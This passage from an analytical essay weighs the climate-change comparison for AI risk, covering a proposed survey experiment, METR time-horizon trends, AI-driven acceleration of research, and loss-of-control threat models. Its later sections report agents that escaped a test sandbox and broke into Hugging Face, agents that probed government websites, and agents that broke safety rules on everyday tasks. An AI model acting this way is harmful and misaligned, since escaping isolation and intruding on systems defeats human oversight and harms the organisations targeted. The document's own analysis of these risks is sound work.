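The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the messages have the same effect. The 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The 0.15 is the difference they want to be able to detect, in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. The 2 is there because answers vary in both groups.

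On a yes-or-no question that divides people about equally, 0.15 standard deviations is 7.5 percentage points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found almost exactly that gap between the beast and virus groups when they offered only two policies. With about 260 people in each group, though, they would have detected a true gap of that size only about four times in ten. Steen and colleagues would have missed it about half the time even in their largest experiment.

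With 700 people in each group, the four messages would need 2,800 participants and all five would need 3,500. Thibodeau and Boroditsky excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited, for reasons such as having taken part in a similar study. To allow for the same losses, the researchers should recruit nearly 4,400 people for all five.

Researchers should also decide in advance which comparison matters most. Five messages make ten pairs, and comparing each pair on five questions gives 50 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, two or three of those would look significant by chance. The obvious main test is whether the climate group expects slower harm than the group that read no analogy.

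Testing whether Republicans and Democrats respond differently would be much more expensive. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between the effects on the two parties would require about four times as many people, or 2,800 for each message. The extra cost may still be worthwhile, since American opinion on climate change depends so heavily on party.

### What the results would mean

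Each of the four positions on the climate comparison would gain support from a different pattern of answers.

| Position | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The comparison undersells the danger | The climate group expects slower harm than the group with no analogy, and is less willing to support early action |
| The slow picture is accurate and alarming | The climate group expects slower harm, but is at least as willing to support limits on AI |
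| The harm will be gradual and manageable | The climate group expects slower harm and more room to adapt, and prefers preparations to limits |
| Speakers should say which feature they mean or choose another comparison | People in the climate group disagree widely about the pace, and adding the statement about speed brings their answers closer together |

These results would show how the comparison affects listeners, but not how fast AI will do harm. If the climate group expected a slow danger and the danger turned out to be slow, the comparison would have given them an accurate expectation.

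The climate message might also make no difference. With 700 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.1 standard deviations, so a result close to zero would rule out all but a very small effect from reading the comparison once, though not an effect from hearing it for years. The researchers could learn a little more about repeated exposure by showing some participants the message several times and questioning everyone again a month later.

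A mixed result is just as plausible. Suppose 50% of people who read no analogy supported strict limits on AI this year, compared with 55% of those who read only the climate comparison and 60% of those who read both the comparison and the statement about speed. Suppose also that those who read only the comparison expected harm to come most slowly. Critics would then be right that the comparison makes the danger sound slow, but a speaker who dropped it for that reason might lose support for the limits she wanted.

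## How fast control could be lost, and with what warning

People who expect slow harm from AI because of the climate comparison are wrong only if the danger develops faster than that. Nobody has seen an AI take over a country, so the evidence about how fast this could happen is indirect. Researchers measure how quickly AI is improving at difficult work, but they disagree about what this implies for human control.

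### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurement is the "time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. An AI that completes nearly every ten-minute task, half of the two-hour tasks and almost no twenty-hour tasks has a horizon of about two hours.

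The two hours are how long the task takes a person. The AI usually finishes several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR times are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so they take longer than someone who knows the code. The AI therefore can't do everything a professional does in two hours.

Horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few hard tasks to find its limit. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

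METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

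### From two working days to four weeks

Suppose an AI can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, or two working days. To reach 160-hour tasks, or four working weeks, its horizon must grow tenfold, or double about 3.3 times. How long that takes depends on which doubling time continues.

| Time per doubling | Basis | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2024 | About 10 months |
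| 3.6 months | The November 2026 update | About 12 months |
| 4 months | A common reading of the earlier chart | About 13 months |
| 207 days | Roughly the longer trend since 2019 | About 23 months |

If recent systems can already do 40-hour tasks, AI is two doublings away from four-week tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach them around the middle of 2027.

Carbon dioxide in the air is rising by about 0.6% a year. At that rate, it would take more than a century to double. It has risen by about half since the Industrial Revolution began. At 3.6 months per doubling, an AI's time horizon rises by half in about two months.

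Carbon dioxide levels and AI capabilities are different things, but doublings are a reasonable unit for both. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a doubling causes, but nobody knows how many doublings separate present AI from a system that could take over, or whether task length is the right thing to count.

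The table also extends a trend well past what METR has measured reliably. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown when it last explained its method, but it pointed out that growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first. The data therefore can't rule out a later slowdown.

### Test tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that this removes much of the judgment that real work requires, and that mistakes have consequences in few of the tasks. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard doesn't show whether a system is reliable.

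The November update partly addresses Witkin's point, and its results support it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train an AI on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but a choice between two research directions may take years to prove right or wrong.

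Present ability looks lower in data from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working on their own completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

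Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks that take people about 16 minutes, after a correction for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. Task lengths extrapolated from test scores are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI. Part of the gap may come from whose work is timed, since an expert in a field can be up to ten times as fast as the outsiders METR employs. A full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about three times.

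Naam also argues that real-world ability is improving much more slowly than forecasts suggest. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at the 80% level grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. But OpenAI's other figures show rapid growth. Agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could do at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as the slowest rate in the table.

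A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI would close it in just under three years at 207 days per doubling. It would take longer if Naam is right that growth is slower at 80% success. His evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence next year, but a much weaker reason to think it will take decades.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A doubling time can get shorter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model could cause a single lasting increase in the pace of progress, but if AI were improving AI research, each advance could increase the pace again.

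METR studied the pace of AI progress at Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speedup was 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

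The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive. The figure came from informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company wouldn't necessarily move 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 55 days of the work 12 times faster but can't speed up the other 45, perhaps because researchers are waiting for experiments. The project would then take about 50 days, so the pace would only double, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below 45 days.

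METR's result warrants caution for other reasons too. The index covers well-specified tasks, which suit AI best, and Anthropic may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam thinks some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR's own team disagreed about the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

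The size of the effect matters for Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Naam, the company says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Even if the pace has doubled, it may not keep doubling. METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Earlier in the year, it also found less dramatic gains when it let six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models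 gained only about 1% and 1.5%, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

Forecasters have also misjudged how capable AI has to be before it speeds up research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI companies would double their pace of research when models could do tasks that take a person about six months, which it expected in early 2028. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's pace doubled more than a year before that, with models whose publicly released counterparts could do tasks of about a week. A long list of tasks that AI still can't do is therefore weak evidence that its effect on research will stay small.

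### Continuous progress can still be fast

In *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), the researcher Tom Davidson argued that AI could advance very quickly without a sudden jump in ability. Once a company has AI that can fully replace its employees, he argued, it could multiply its workforce about 100,000 times by running copies. He added that if the copies did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

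Gradual progress so far offers limited reassurance, mainly because AI could go from slightly worse than a company's researchers to slightly better in a few ordinary weeks. It could then improve much faster, because so many copies of it would be working on the research. Someone who watched only the test scores might not recognise those weeks as important.

The condition in Davidson's argument has not yet been met. METR understood from Anthropic that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although its researchers described "signs of life". Running many copies of an AI is also less useful than it sounds, because the copies would face the shortage of computing power that Christiano concedes.

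Forecasts of when full automation could come rely on extrapolation. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends a short data series from one company, Anthropic, and projects that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A delay of two or three years would be a large error in his forecast, but the change would still come much sooner than most people expect from a problem like climate change.

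### From capability to loss of control

An AI that can do four weeks of programming does not necessarily have a reason to seize power or the means to keep it. To take control, it would also need access to important systems, and people would have to fail to stop it. The steps from programming ability to taking control, which Christiano set out in his lectures, are far less certain than the trend in task length. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous", according to Boston 25 News. The report found early signs of some relevant abilities, but at levels too low to enable a loss of control.

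Marcus's point about reliability matters here because an unreliable system would give people more warning. Suppose a takeover required ten consecutive steps, and an AI had an even chance of succeeding at each. It would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, and many of the failures would be easy to notice. If it had a 95% chance at each step, it would complete all ten about 60% of the time, and people might see no failed attempts beforehand. This arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attempt, though a capable AI might be able to try again. Still, it shows how quickly warnings could become rarer as systems improve.

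A slow loss of influence depends more on how much work companies give to AI. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, fasterplease argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A test described in UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* gives them reason to hesitate. Leading agents dealt with emails, calendars and bills, and broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. In one task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect payments 40.3% of the time.

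AI companies are adopting their own systems much faster. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. This difference matters for the climate comparison because slow adoption in offices and hospitals could make gradual disempowerment take decades, while researchers in a few laboratories could still hand over enough of their work to make a sudden takeover possible.

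### What outsiders can see

Anyone can check the temperature records that climate scientists publish, but the most capable AI systems run inside companies for weeks or months before the public hears of them. METR found that several of the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. An estimate of the acceleration in the company's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had been 1.7 times, and the unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could have missed part of the change.

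METR's public chart was also of limited use for six months of 2026. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure the strongest systems, and it published its harder tests in November. At the growth rate measured in those tests, time horizons would have more than tripled over those six months.

Even outsiders with access can't always tell the public what they saw. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the evidence risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He may be right, but then companies have the strongest reason to withhold the evidence that is most useful for judging a fast danger.

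Companies' own accounts are a poor substitute for outside studies. METR (2026) judged in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR also found that Anthropic's public report of August understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access, and no outsider has published a comparable study of the other companies.

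### The Hugging Face incident and the response

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had escaped a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They were looking for information that would help them in OpenAI's test. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that other companies then reviewed their own testing, and that Anthropic and Meta found breaches they hadn't known about. People may therefore have missed earlier warnings.

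In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow development. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, the company paused training of its latest models after disclosing that agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If this continued without enough safeguards, he wrote, a more capable swarm than the one in July could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian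 countries. Under his plan, companies would continue until their models approached dangerous abilities, then slow down or stop until they had effective safeguards.

This forecast will be hard to check. If the internet still works in September 2027, Amodei can say that companies added safeguards, while skeptics can say there was nothing to prevent.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down. President Trump rejected new limits two days after Amodei's essay and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. One bill would require developers to be able to switch their models off, and another would pause advanced development until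 a regulator had set safety limits.

### Did the warning work?

Someone who thinks warning shots work can point to how quickly the companies reacted. OpenAI's documented research time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew significantly faster after the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. Rival executives endorsed a slower pace within days of each other, though nobody had died and the damage was small compared with what they said they feared.

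Others see the same months as evidence that warning shots fail. The United States still has no binding limit on developing advanced AI. METR found Anthropic's progress running at about twice its earlier pace in October, after the company's chief executive had asked the industry to slow down. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late*, a column that supports the slowdown, predicts that "nothing much will be done now", because companies can't restrain themselves and governments can use national security as an excuse.

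However, six weeks is a short time to judge Anthropic. Its newest models came from work that began before the essay, and Amodei had proposed coordinated limits, which no company can adopt alone. Legislators seldom act within a few months either. The column suggests that a survivable disaster might force them to, as thalidomide did. Doctors prescribed that drug to pregnant women, and it left thousands of babies with severe disabilities. Its makers withdrew it in Britain in 1961, and the United States tightened its drug laws the next year, but Britain did not pass its main Medicines Act until 1968.

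Even if Christiano is right about the next three years, an AI law might arrive in time on the American timetable, but it would not on the British one. The warning from thalidomide was also unusually clear, since people could see the injuries and trace them to one product, and the harm stopped growing once doctors stopped prescribing it.

People who blame the incident on poor security deny that it was a warning about takeover. They point to the safeguards that people had switched off, and to the known precautions that Kapoor and Narayanan think would have prevented the attack. GZERO Media expects AI to cause real crises but finds the argument for extinction risk vague. It notes that companies planning to sell shares benefit when people think their products are all-powerful. It still wants regulation, and hopes a crisis will bring it about.

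The security explanation is probably correct about July, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A company that can't isolate a system during a test whose time and conditions it chose will find it harder to control one that thousands of employees use every day. Three companies also discovered breaches within about a month, so careless testing was common in the industry.

It is too early to tell whether the warning worked. Future incidents may help settle the dispute about security. If carelessness was the main cause, breaches should become rarer once companies take the precautions that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, even as agents grow more capable. If agents keep getting out of environments that outside experts had checked, the problem lies in the agents too. This test requires companies to keep reporting their breaches, and in most places they still choose what to disclose.
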